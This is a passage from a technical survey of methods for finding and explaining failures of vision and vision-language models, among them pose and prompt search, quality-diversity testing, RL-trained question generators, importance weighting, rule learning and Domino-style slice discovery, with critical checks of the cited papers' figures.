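Following these slopes produced the wanted label in 92% of trials for the median pair of object and label, compared with 78% for random search. Part of this difference may come from extra renders. Both methods ran for 100 steps, but the gradient search used 18 renders per step, while random search used one. The gradient search needed that many because it had nine parameters, with each angle stored as a sine and a cosine. A third version, which used a differentiable renderer to calculate the slopes directly, reached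 only 32%. Its slopes were noisy and its images were of lower quality.

Of the poses that Inception-v3 misread with high confidence, 75.5% also fooled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different data. 99.9% also fooled the older classifier AlexNet, but this is less informative because AlexNet got 99.7% of random poses of these objects wrong. These networks date from 2012 to 2018 and engineers have since replaced them, so the percentages don't describe current models, but the test would work just as well on a newer one.

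### Many similar failures or fewer different ones

Scenes near a known failure are likely to fail too, so a guided search that finds one failure keeps sampling around it. According to Dreossi and colleagues, VerifAI's active samplers are efficient at producing similar counterexamples, while its passive samplers are suited to producing diverse sets. An engineer needs many similar failures to find the exact distance at which a detector starts to miss cars, but they add little to a search for other kinds of failure.

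Requiring a minimum distance between counterexamples, such as the 0.5 in the collage experiments, prevents near-duplicates. Quality-diversity search goes further and looks for the worst case in every part of the feature space. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a classifier of handwritten digits and to a simulated car that a neural network steers from camera images.

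The search stores images in a grid called a feature map, with at most one image per cell. For the digits, one axis might be the boldness of the stroke and the other its tilt. The search picks a filled cell at random and slightly bends the curves that make up its digit. It then measures the boldness and tilt of the new image to find its cell, and runs the classifier on it. The image's score is the classifier's confidence in the right digit minus its highest confidence in any wrong one, so a negative score is a failure. A 5 that gets 0.48 for "5" and 0.45 for "6" scores 0.03, which is a near miss. The search puts the new image in its cell if the cell is empty or holds an image with a higher score. It repeats these steps until the time is up.

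The search picks a cell at random instead of the worst-scoring one, so it keeps exploring regions without failures. The finished map shows where failures occur and where the search came close but found none.

Zohdinasab and colleagues chose the axes by hand. They looked at sample images, named features and rated them, then searched for a computed measure that matched the ratings. They dropped digit smoothness because raters agreed in only 66% of cases and no measure correlated with their ratings.

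In an hour of testing on images of the digit 5, DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells for every pair of features. With boldness and tilt as axes, it produced about 7,300 failing images, compared with 111 for DLFuzz and 43 for DeepJanus. DLFuzz alters pixels, while DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar inputs that the system treats differently. On the driving task, DeepHyperion found failures in an average of at least 10.5 cells in ten hours, with the average depending on the features. Comparing the tools by cells favours DeepHyperion because it was built to fill this map, but it also found more failures in total.

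The best pair of axes on the driving task, with failures in 53 cells, was the car's average distance from the lane centre and the variation in its steering. Both are properties of the drive, so nobody can set them in advance. They describe how the car left its lane, while an axis such as the sharpest bend describes a road on which it might do so again.

### Searching with text prompts

With an image generator, researchers can search over text prompts. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, started with a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and collected the images that the classifier ResNet-50 misclassified. A captioning model described these images. They then used each caption as a new prompt and measured whether the classifier failed more often on the new images. Finally,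 they tested the caption's sentences one at a time and dropped adjectives to find a short description that still raised the failure rate.

Wiles and colleagues picked three labels at random and chose by hand the wrong label to look for:

| Object and wrong label | Condition found | Any serious error | This wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, "bee" | on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | 0.0014% → 0.72% |
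| Crayfish, "chainlink fence" | in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | 0.00047% → 1.73% |
| Persian cat, "snow leopard" | green background | 0.11% → 0.64% | 0.00022% → 0.0032% |

The method compares two failure rates, so it establishes an error slice, at least among generated images. However, it can require generating a very large number of images. For the plain cat prompt, the search generated 9.1 million images to collect 20 that the classifier labeled as snow leopards.

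The automatic search can also miss a related condition that causes the same error more often. When Wiles and colleagues wrote a prompt for a Persian cat walking in snow, the classifier labeled the images "snow leopard" five times as often as it did with the green background. The search depends on what the generator draws when the prompt doesn't specify a setting, and the generator may rarely put a Persian cat in snow.

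*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) measured this problem with cars in 100 combinations of colour, background and type. Some combinations made up less than 0.01% of 40,000 images generated from the prompt "An image of a car". When the prompts named each combination in turn, every combination made up at least 0.5% of the images, compared with 1% for an even spread.

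Naming every combination soon becomes impractical, so Metzen and colleagues used combinatorial testing. Three features with two values each, such as day or night, dry or rainy, and car or bus, give eight combinations, but four scenes cover every pair of values: a car on a dry day, a bus on a rainy day, a bus on a dry night and a car on a rainy night. If a failure depends on only two features, one of the four scenes will include the pair of values that causes it.

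The main test examined how classifiers label minivans that vary in viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. These attributes have 18,720 possible combinations, but 1,230 prompts are enough to cover every combination of values for any three of them. The search generated 16 images for each prompt and ranked the prompts by median score, so that a few badly drawn images could not decide the result. It kept only this ranking and tested no further prompts. Because the prompts cover only 6.6% of the full combinations, the search could miss a failure that occurs only when all five attributes have particular values.

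One of the worst prompts described a small orange minivan from behind, in front of a snowy forest. The classifier ViT-B/16 mistook 300 of 1,000 such minivans for snowplows, although none of these features misled it on its own. Metzen and colleagues suggest that orange paint and snow are more common with snowplows than with minivans, and that the rear view hides the absence of a plow.

A newer classifier, ConvNeXt-B, misclassified only 1% of the generated images, but it misclassified 6 of 16 matching real photographs as snowplows. Sixteen photographs are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a reason not to clear a model just because it passes on generated images.

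### Models trained to find failures

VLMs that answer questions about images have become common since 2022, and a search can now vary the question while keeping the image the same. In 2026, two groups each trained a VLM to write questions that another VLM answers wrongly. Most of the information these searches keep from earlier attempts is in the questioner's weights, which change as it learns which questions cause errors.

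Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. The questioner and the model under test were both copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small VLM, and the images were 1,000 photographs from COCO. A larger VLM judged whether each question was valid ($V = 1$) and whether the answer was correct ($C = 1$). The reward was

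$$R = \lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{meaning}} + \delta_{\text{wording}})\,V\,(1-C) - \lambda_2\,(1-V)$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are fixed weights. The questioner thus earns something only for a valid question with a wrong answer, and pays for an invalid one. The first $\delta$ is large if the question differs in meaning from earlier successful questions about the same image. The second is $1/(1+k)$ if $k$ stored questions began with the same two words, so the hundredth "How many" earns only 0.01 from this term.

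The trained questioner drew wrong answers to 47.6% of its valid questions, compared with 39.9% for the best method without reinforcement learning and 32.2% for the same questioner before training. Its questions tested 126 distinct skills, such as recognising traffic signs or detecting damage, and the best baseline's questions tested 109. The paper's conclusion wrongly presents these two skill counts as counts of failures. Eleven skills appeared only with one or both of the reinforcement learning variants, and six appeared only with the baselines. The variant that first trained on existing test questions had the highest rate of wrong answers, 50.7%, but covered no more skills than the untrained questioner.

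Jain and colleagues also tested the search without the two $\delta$ terms, which encourage variety. The questioner then drew wrong answers to 66.7% of its questions, but it reused the same few question forms, and the number of skills fell to 108. This narrower search would have looked like the best if judged by failure rate alone.

*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) controls variety in advance. Its questioner is given one of 24 topics, such as colour or counting, and one of eight ways to make a question harder, such as negation or a hypothetical change. It writes several questions for each image and topic, and training makes the most successful ones more likely and the least successful less likely. After four rounds, the accuracy of the target model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had fallen from 86.6% to 65.5%. More rounds lowered it further, but the questions stopped getting harder for other VLMs,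 so Xu and colleagues stopped at four.

The questions exposed several weaknesses that a person can describe. The target's counting became unreliable above five objects, and its answer could change when a question said "closer to the camera" instead of "closer to you". Xu and colleagues also compare their questioner with untrained ones by how often GPT-4o answers wrongly. That comparison is doubtful because it gives GPT-4o an error rate of 34.47%, exactly the same as the target's, while another table in the paper gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 83.86%.

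### When another VLM judges the answers

A simulator records the car's position, but a newly invented question has no reference answer. Jain and colleagues compared the VLM that judged their final results with human raters. The two agreed on 80% of questions about validity and 75% of questions about whether the answer was wrong.

Suppose the judge misjudges a quarter of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the true failure rate is $f$, the measured rate is $0.75f + 0.25(1-f)$. A measured 47.6% would correspond to a true rate of 45.2%, and about 71% of the reported failures would be real. For the untrained questioner, a measured 32.2% would correspond to 14.4%, and about a third of the reported failures would be real. The actual errors may be distributed differently, and some of the disagreements may be the raters' mistakes. But the judge's errors are likely to make up a larger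 share of the reported failures when the model under test is better.

Training can make this worse, because a questioner rewarded by a judge is also rewarded for questions that confuse the judge. Jain and colleagues limited this risk by using a VLM from another company for the final evaluation. However, their training judge came from the same Qwen family as the model under test, so the two may share mistakes, and the questioner gets no reward for a failure that the judge overlooks. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times and accepted its verdict only if it was consistent and confident. The accepted verdicts matched human ones in 88% of cases. The rest matched in 61%, and people decided those cases instead. For a safety-relevant failure, a person should check the individual images before anyone acts on the result.

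### Why the failure rate in a search is not the rate in use

FuzzingRL raised the target model's error rate from 13% to 34% without changing the model. A directed search favors scenes where the model is likely to fail, so the failure rate depends on the search as much as on the model. Even in an undirected search, the rate depends on how scenes are sampled. Alcorn and colleagues' 97% failure rate, for example, holds only if every pose is equally likely.

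The same caution applies within a single region. Zohdinasab and colleagues compute the share of failing inputs in each cell of the map and call it high if it exceeds 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval exceeds 0.65. At the usual 95% level, 18 failures out of 20 would meet this standard, but 9 out of 10 would not. The interval accounts for small samples but not for how the search chose the inputs, most of which are variations on ones it kept because they had failed or come close to failing.

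Importance weights can correct the bias if the engineer knows two distributions, the distribution $p$ of scenes in use and the distribution $q$ from which the search drew its scenes. Each failure counts in proportion to how much more or less common its scene is in use than in the search:

$$\text{failure rate in use} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]$$

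Suppose rainy nights make up 2% of driving but half of the 1,000 scenes in a search. The detector fails on 200 of the 500 rainy-night scenes and on 10 of the other 500, so its raw failure rate is 21%. A rainy-night failure has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and any other failure has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The corrected rate is (200 × 0.04 + 10 × 1.96)/1000, or 2.8%.

More than two thirds of this estimate comes from the ten ordinary failures, each of which counts as much as 49 failures on rainy nights. These failures carry so much weight because the search drew half its scenes from rainy nights and so sampled ordinary scenes less often than they occur in use. If it had drawn no ordinary scenes, no weights could have corrected the estimate, because $q$ must be above zero wherever the model can fail in use.

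Weights are easy to calculate for uniform sampling and for each round of the cross-entropy method. Reuven Rubinstein devised that method to estimate the probabilities of rare events. Bayesian optimisation and DeepHyperion choose scenes in ways that give no simple $q$. For a VLM questioner, $p$ is the larger obstacle because nobody knows how often users will ask each question. For driving, $p$ has to come from driving records, which have the least data on the rare conditions that a search tends to find.

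A practical safeguard is to draw some of the scenes directly from $p$. If a tenth of them come from $p$, no weight can exceed 10, and those scenes alone also give a rough estimate of the failure rate.

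## Turning failing scenes into rules and scenario programs

A search produces a list of failing scenes, each a row of feature values. To turn the list into a description such as "misses cars closer than 9 metres", the engineer has to find what the rows have in common and what separates them from the scenes the model handled correctly.

### Error tables

Dreossi and colleagues collect their counterexamples in an error table, which has one row for each misread image and one column for each feature. For example, one row describes a Toyota in a tunnel, on background 12, at a brightness of 0.9, with two numbers for the car's position. They analyse ordered features, such as brightness, separately from unordered ones, such as car model, because unordered values cannot be meaningfully averaged.

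For the unordered columns, Dreossi and colleagues count which combinations of values occur most often. Ten columns have 45 pairs, 120 triples and 1,023 subsets in all, so they suggest limiting the size of the combinations. This counting produced the sentence about white cars on forest roads. In a later experiment, the most frequent cars were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, and the most frequent backgrounds were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre. They point to the cars' unusual designs and the many background details that the detector misidentified as cars.

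For the ordered columns, they use principal component analysis. It finds the direction $v$ in feature space along which the failing scenes $m$ vary most:

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \operatorname{Var}(v \cdot m)$$

Each feature has one entry in $v$, and a large entry means the feature varies a lot among the failures. In one set of 500 counterexamples, the largest entries were 0.74 for the first car's sideways position, 0.45 for brightness and 0.44 for contrast.

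Dreossi and colleagues interpret these numbers in two opposite ways. They first explain that a feature with a large entry is a "don't care", because the detector fails whatever the feature's value. A few lines later, they conclude from the large entries that the detector is not robust to changes in position, brightness and contrast. In the later experiment, position again had the largest entry, 0.77. This time they conclude that the detector is more sensitive to changes in the picture settings than to the arrangement of the cars, which fits only the "don't care" reading.

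A small example shows why neither reading is safe. Suppose position and brightness both range from 0 to 1, and the detector fails whenever brightness is below 0.2, regardless of the car's position. Among the failures, position has a standard deviation of 0.29 and brightness has one of 0.06, so the component points almost entirely along position, which has no effect on whether the detector fails. But the failures would look the same if the generator had never set brightness above 0.2, and in that case brightness might not matter either. Telling these two cases apart requires the passing scenes, which an error table leaves out.

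Dreossi and colleagues then restricted the generator to the parts of the feature space that their analysis had picked out. In 10,000 tries it produced 329 misread pictures, compared with 103 for uniform sampling, 96 for uniform sampling with a minimum distance, and 287 for Halton sampling. The failure rate was therefore 3.3% inside the restricted region and 1.0% under uniform sampling of the whole space, a comparison that the table lacks.

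It is unclear why Halton sampling found nearly three times as many failures as uniform sampling, since both cover the same space and should find failures at similar rates. The error table yielded only 15% more failures than Halton sampling. The experiment also used the counts and the principal components together, so the counts alone may have produced the whole gain.

### Learning rules from failures and successes

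Kim and colleagues kept the passing scenes. For each of four Scenic programs, they generated 950 scenes to learn from and another 950 for testing, rendered them in Grand Theft Auto V and ran SqueezeDet on the images. They labelled each scene as passing or failing using the F1 threshold of 0.8, then put its feature values and label in one row of a table. They also calculated some features that the game does not supply, such as the distance to the other car.

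They learned rules from this table in two ways. The first was a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the scenes on the feature and threshold that best separate failures from successes. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals $2p(1-p)$ when a share $p$ of the group's scenes fail. Suppose 35 of 100 scenes fail, so the impurity is 0.455. Splitting at a distance of 9 m gives 30 close scenes with 24 failures and 70 distant scenes with 11. The average impurity, weighted by group size, drops to 0.28. Each path from the top of the finished tree to an end point is a rule that combines all the conditions along the way.

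An anchor is a rule built around a single scene $x$. It is a set of conditions that $x$ meets and that almost guarantee the same label for any other scene $z$ that meets them:

$$\Pr\big[\,r(z) = r(x) \;\big|\; z \text{ meets the conditions}\,\big] \geq \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ might be 95%. Finding an anchor requires labels for very many scenes, and rendering them all would take too long. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) to predict the label from the feature values, and used its prediction as $r$. This means the anchors explain the random forest's predictions, which may not match the detector's actual behavior.

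For this reason the last step matters most. Kim and colleagues added each rule to its Scenic program as a requirement, generated 500 new images and ran the detector on them. The table gives the best failure rule for each scenario:

| Scenario | Rule | Failures before | Failures with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car juts out over a traffic island | distance at most 8.84 m; model Pranger; x coordinate at most −200.76 | 34.7% | 87.2% |
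| One car hides another at a T-junction | nearer car closer than 11.3 m; after 7:30; any weather except "neutral" | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merge, with the rising sun ahead | before 8:00; "neutral" weather; first car's heading at most 218.08°; third car's red value at most 95 | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| One car cuts in while an oncoming car crosses the centre line | a particular model for each of three cars; limits on the colours of two of them | 10.4% | 57.3% |

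In the traffic-island scenario, 87.2% of 500 images is 436 failures. The 95% confidence interval is

$$0.872 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.872 \times 0.128}{500}}$$

or 84.3% to 90.1%, far above the original 34.7%. The interval covers only the luck of the draw among scenes from this program in this game. Kim and colleagues also picked the best of four rules by their results on these same images, which favours the winner slightly. It makes no difference here, because the runner-up reached only 73.0%. At the T-junction, three of the four rules scored between 41.8% and 44.9%, and with a margin of about 4 points either way, 500 images cannot show which is best.

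The same procedure also gives rules for success. On the traffic island, requiring an x coordinate of at least −198.1 raised the share of correct images from 65.3% to 89.4%. In the other three scenarios, the best rules raised it from 72.3% to 82.3%, from 61.7% to 79.4% and from 89.6% to 96.2%.

### What the rules do and don't explain

A condition in a failure rule may have nothing to do with the failure. At the T-junction, the failure and success rules both require a time after 7:30 and any weather except "neutral", so these conditions cannot separate failure from success. The rules differ in the distance, which is below 11.3 m in one and above it in the other, and in the list of car models that the success rule adds. A tree produces such shared conditions because a path includes every split on the way down, even one that mattered only for scenes on another branch.

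Other conditions make sense only at one location. Kim and colleagues fixed the camera's position and direction in every scenario, so an engineer can translate the x coordinate of −198.1 into a distance of about 11 m from the camera. The car's heading of 218.08° in the merging scenario is also a compass direction on the game's map. The program lets that car's angle to the road vary by only 10 degrees, so the rule divides a very narrow range.

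The pedestrians that the game added at random can also cause a scene to be labeled "incorrect". If a scene has two cars and the detector finds both but also boxes a pedestrian as a car, F1 is 4/5. A scene counts as correct only if F1 exceeds 0.8, so this one counts as a failure even though the detector missed no car. Kim and colleagues suspected such interference in the T-junction scenario, where anchors did no better than trees.

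Kim and colleagues found that the failure rules had very low recall on the test scenes, meaning that the rules covered few of the failing scenes, and in some cases none. They also report that the four rules cover 69.2%, 95.6%, 89.8% and 87.1% of the original feature space, which cannot be right if "cover" has its usual meaning. The traffic-island rule allows only one of 14 car models. If the program draws all models with equal probability, the rule covers at most 1/14 of the scenes, or 7.1%, even before the limit on distance. The figures can't be the share left out either, because the traffic-island rule would then cover 30.8%, still above 7.1%.

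The rule for the car cutting in is even narrower. Fixing three car models leaves one scene in 2,744, and the colour limits reduce this to about one in 180,000. Of the 950 training scenes, probably only the one the method built the anchor around met all the conditions. All other information about this region came from the random forest's predictions. The 57.3% failure rate on new images from the region is impressive, but the rule covers only a tiny part of the scenario.

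The low recall limits what an engineer can do with a rule. The traffic-island rule covers at most 7.1% of the scenes, and 87.2% of those fail, so it accounts for at most 18% of all failures in the scenario. If the vehicle stopped relying on the detector whenever the rule applied, the failure rate in the remaining scenes would be about 31%, down from 34.7%. The rule is a good starting point for debugging and can generate failing images for retraining. The success rules are more useful for a safety argument, although their best-case failure rate on the traffic island, 10.6%, is still high.

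### Adding information from inside the network

Kim and colleagues also tried to improve the rules by using the network's neuron activations. For each image, they recorded which neurons in one of SqueezeDet's middle layers were active. They then trained a decision tree on these on/off values to find the activation pattern most closely associated with correct detections, and another associated with incorrect ones.

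They used the patterns to split "correct" into "correct, with the pattern" and "correct, without it", and split "incorrect" in the same way. The rule learners then looked for conditions on the scene's features that predict each of the four labels. The idea is that images for which the network's internal behavior is similar probably share a cause, so a rule for them should be easier to find.

In all four scenarios, the most precise rule for successes used the patterns. It beat the best rule without them by 5.1 points on the traffic island, but by only 0.7 to 1.2 points in the other three. For failures, the rules without patterns did better in three of the four scenarios. In the scenario where a car cuts in, the region that the tree with patterns found for failures had a lower failure rate (9.9%) than the scenario as a whole.

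Kim and colleagues attribute this to the patterns' low support, which measures how closely a pattern goes with its label. Support was 51% to 82% for correct images and 17.5% to 27.6% for incorrect ones. If support is the share of images with a given label that show the pattern, the rule learner had very few examples of failure to learn from. In the cutting-in scenario, about 99 of the 950 training scenes failed, and a pattern with 21% support would appear in about 21 of them. Support was probably lower for failures because correct detections resemble one another inside the network, while failures have several different causes and so no common pattern.

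### Varying one misread image

A learned rule shows where failures are concentrated, but not which of its conditions causes them. The Pranger might be difficult because of its shape, its paint or its size. To find out, an engineer can change one feature and keep the others as they are. Fremont and colleagues did this with a single image, in which a SqueezeDet network mistook one car, seen from behind at a slight angle, for three. They wrote nine Scenic programs that each reproduce the scene but let some of its features vary, and generated 150 images from each. The detector found almost every car, so the results differ mainly in precision:

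| What could vary | Precision |
|---|---|
| model and colour | 80.3% |
| position and angle | 67.5% |
| small changes to position, heading and colour | 62.8% |
| background, model and colour | 61.3% |
| position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| model and position, with the car close | 58.6% |
| position, with the car close | 53.1% |
| position, with the car close and at the same apparent angle | 52.4% |
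| background | 50.5% |

If precision rises when a feature is allowed to vary, its original value probably contributed to the failure. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the car's model, angle and closeness to the camera all contributed, though the car's model mattered less when the car was close, and that the background mattered least.

The background strongly affected precision, which was 80.3% when the car's model and colour varied and 61.3% when the background varied too. The original background was easier than average, however, so it did not cause this failure. The evidence on closeness is weaker. Keeping the car close lowered precision from 58.9% to 52.4%, but each figure has a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, because 150 images at about 55% precision contain only some 270 predicted boxes.

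Retraining provided a further test. Fremont and colleagues replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images with new ones and measured the detector on 400 general road scenes:

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| none | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| the misread image, cropped, flipped and blurred | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| any car close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| any car close to the camera at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

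Variations on the single image made the detector worse, presumably because it overfitted to them. The broadest description raised precision the most but lowered recall by about one point. Kim and colleagues' traffic-island rule, found for a SqueezeDet network trained on other images from the same game, also involves close cars. Because two different methods point to the same weakness, closeness is a more credible cause than either result alone would make it.

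### From photographs to simulator parameters

All of these methods start from feature values, which photographs from a real camera do not have. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) introduced HUDD, which groups failing photographs by how neurons inside the network contributed to its output. For each photograph, HUDD works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and calculates each neuron's share of the contribution. The shares in one layer form a heatmap. For each layer, HUDD measures the distance between every two photographs' heatmaps and repeatedly merges the closest groups. It then keeps the groups from the layer where they are tightest.

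An engineer then looks through each group for a common cause. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) gives two examples from systems that monitor a car's interior: an object lying in a child seat, and a face turned so far left that one eye is hidden. But the engineer may notice the turned head and overlook that all the faces in the group are lit from the same side.

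Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, replace this inspection with a search in a simulator. Their method, SEDE, takes each HUDD group $C$ and looks for simulated images that belong to it. The group's most central photograph is its medoid, and its radius is the distance from the medoid to the farthest member. A simulated image $i$ belongs to the group if

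$$\frac{\text{heatmap distance}(i, \text{medoid}(C))}{\text{radius}(C)} \leq 1$$

A genetic algorithm first produces a diverse set of such images by repeatedly varying and recombining the best parameter settings so far. A second search finds a failing image close to each of these, and a third finds a passing image as close as possible to each failing one. These pairs of nearly identical images mark the boundary between failing and passing images.

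Because the simulator's settings are known for every image, a rule learner can now describe the boundary in words. Fahmy and colleagues use PART, which writes a list of rules for the reader to apply in order, stopping at the first that fits. One of their examples, for a network that estimates which way a person's head is facing, goes as follows:

1. Head turned more than 50.34°: incorrect.
2. Head turned less than 13.34°: correct.
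3. Head tilted more than 60° and turned more than 30°: incorrect.
4. Head tilted at most 60°: correct.
5. Anything else: incorrect.

For a head turned 40° and not tilted, the first rule that fits is number 4, so the prediction is "correct". Together, the rules predict that the network fails if the head is turned more than 50.34°, or if it is turned at least 13.34° and tilted more than 60°. Rule 3 is unnecessary because rule 5 would catch the same cases.

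Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on networks for head poses and facial landmarks from IEE Sensing, a supplier of in-car sensors. They report that accuracy drops by up to 80% inside the regions that the rules describe. Like any method with a fixed list of features, SEDE cannot identify a cause missing from the list. It also assumes that a simulated image with a heatmap like those of the photographs fails for the same reason as they do, an assumption that Kim and colleagues did not need.

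### Logic rules from scene graphs

Kim and colleagues' rules refer to the first, second and third car, which works only if every scene has the same cast. In ordinary traffic the number of objects changes, and the useful condition is often that a scene contains some object of a certain kind. Collevati, Eiter and Higuera (2025), in *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, learn rules of this form:

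```
hard(S) :- contains(S, V), utility_bike(V), north(V).
```

In words, a scene S is hard for the detector if it contains a vehicle V that is a utility bike and faces north. The input is a scene graph for every image, a list of its objects with their properties and relations. Inductive logic programming then searches for rules that follow from the graphs of the misread images but not from those of the correctly read ones. In their notation, with background facts $B$, failures $E^+$ and successes $E^-$, the rules $h$ should satisfy

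$$B \cup h \models E^+ \quad\text{and}\quad B \cup h \not\models E^-$$

A real detector rarely fails on every scene of a given kind, so the programs that search for rules have to allow exceptions. FastLAS, one of the three that Collevati and colleagues used, looks for the set of rules with the lowest total penalty. In one setting, the penalty is 20 for each rule, 4 for each failure left unexplained and 2 for each success wrongly called hard. A rule that covers 10 failures and 6 successes adds 20 + 12 = 32 to the total and removes 40, so FastLAS keeps it. If it covered only 7 failures, it would remove 28, and FastLAS would drop it.

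To test the method on known weaknesses, Collevati and colleagues deliberately introduced some by training YOLOv5 detectors on 10,000 synthetic images of vehicles in which five kinds, including utility bikes, each made up only 0.05% of the vehicles. Rarity alone did not cause failures, and a detector that only had to tell land vehicles from air vehicles found all of them. Failures appeared when a rare kind resembled a kind in another category. For example, when utility bikes belonged to the category "urban bicycles" and mountain bikes to "sports bicycles", recall for urban bicycles was 80%.

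The three programs, run with many different settings, produced rules for all nine weak categories, and nearly all the rules named the planted vehicle. For urban bicycles, 98.7% of the rules mentioned utility bikes. About 36% also mentioned that the bike faced north, and 34% that it faced south. These directions are the more interesting finding because nobody had planted them, but they only just passed Collevati and colleagues' one-third threshold for accepting a condition. After the researchers added images of utility bikes facing north or south and of the other rare kinds, recall for urban bicycles rose to 94%.

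These percentages are shares of rules, not of failures, so a program that writes many rules affects them more than one that writes few. In a second experiment, on ImageNet photographs, FastLAS wrote 151 of the 185 rules for leisure vehicles, while Popper, another program, wrote three. To find out how serious a condition is, an engineer still has to measure the failure rate on new images that meet it, as Kim and colleagues did.

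The photographs also had no scene graphs, so Collevati and colleagues had GPT-4.1 draft them, with properties such as the background, the time of day and the vehicle's orientation, and then corrected them by hand. The rules again identified the planted vehicles, though only FastLAS found them in all four weak categories. Rule learning can therefore work on real photographs, but drafting and correcting the graphs required a list of properties chosen in advance and a person to check every graph.

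## Finding error slices in real images by clustering

Collevati and colleagues had to choose a list of properties before they could learn rules from photographs. Slice discovery methods need no such list. They compute an embedding for every photograph, look for groups of photographs with similar embeddings on which the model often errs, and then identify what the photographs in each group have in common. They can find a property that nobody thought of, provided photographs with that property have similar embeddings.

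### Defining an error slice

Let $D$ be a set of images with the same true label and $S$ the part of it that shares some property. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, compare the model's accuracy on $S$ with its average accuracy on $D$. In terms of error rates, $S$ is an error slice if

$$\mathrm{err}(S) - \mathrm{err}(D) > \tau$$

They set $\tau$ at 20 percentage points. Suppose a detector misses 200 of 2,000 stop signs, an error rate of 10%. Snow partly covers 100 of the signs, and the detector misses 40 of these. The error rate on snowy signs is 40%, 30 points above the average, so they form an error slice.

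Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, compare the slice with the remaining images instead and require a difference of 10 points. The detector misses 160 of the other 1,900 signs, or 8.4%, so the difference is 31.6 points. If the slice makes up a share $s$ of the images, the two measures are related by

$$\mathrm{err}(S) - \mathrm{err}(D) = (1-s)\,\big[\mathrm{err}(S) - \mathrm{err}(D \setminus S)\big]$$

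The choice hardly matters for a small slice, but it halves the gap for a slice containing half of the images. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), a paper on medical images, also compares images that have a property to images of the same label that lack it.

The 200 missed signs together have an error rate of 100%, but they are not a slice because they are not coherent, meaning that no description fits them all. The formulas do not measure coherence, so researchers have to test for it separately.

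### How Domino works

Domino has three steps. It first computes an embedding for every image. For photographs it uses CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space. For chest X-rays and EEGs (recordings of brain activity), Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar models on the data and the accompanying doctors' reports.

Domino then sorts the images into clusters with a mixture model, which assumes that every image comes from one of several clusters and estimates what each cluster looks like. For image $i$, let $z_i$ be the embedding, $y_i$ the true label and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's prediction. Domino chooses the clusters $S_1, \dots, S_k$ that maximise

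$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The first factor is the cluster's share of all images. The second is high if the image lies near the cluster's centre, and the last two are high if the image's label and prediction are common in the cluster. The expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between estimating which cluster each image belongs to and adjusting the clusters to fit those estimates.

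The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with position. Suppose the classifier has missed the bird in a photograph, and the image could go into either of two clusters, which are the same size and have the same share of images labelled "bird". Cluster A fits the image's position 100 times better, but the classifier predicts "no bird" for 50% of the images in A and 90% of those in B. With $\gamma = 1$, the prediction counts in favour of B by a factor of only 1.8, so the image goes to A. With $\gamma = 10$, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the factor is $1.8^{10} \approx 357$, and the image goes to B. A high $\gamma$ therefore groups errors of the same type, but the images in a group may look less alike.

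Domino fits 25 clusters and ranks them by how much the predictions in each differ from the labels. If 90% of a cluster's images are labelled "bird" and the classifier predicts "bird" for 30%, the score is |0.9 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.7| = 1.2. If the classifier predicts "bird" for 88% instead, the score is 0.04.

In its last step, Domino describes each cluster with a phrase. It averages the embeddings in the cluster and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class, since otherwise the nearest word to a cluster of birds would usually be "bird". It then returns the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. For ImageNet, the candidates were the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, each placed in the template "a photo of". The phrase describes how the cluster differs from its class, which may not be why the classifier fails on it. For example,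 if most of the misclassified birds on water happen to be white, Domino may return "white".

### The test on 1,235 settings

Testing whether a method finds the right slices requires knowing what those slices are. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore built 1,235 settings (984 with photographs, 221 with X-rays and 30 with EEGs) by selecting or relabelling data so that a classifier would do badly on a known slice. It would do badly because the slice was rare in the training data, was partly mislabelled, or broke a correlation in that data. For example, if most birds in the training data appear against the sky, the classifier may overlook birds elsewhere. A setting counted only if the trained classifier was at least 10 points less accurate on the slice.

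Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The main measure was precision-at-10, the share of a cluster's ten most typical images that belong to the planted slice.

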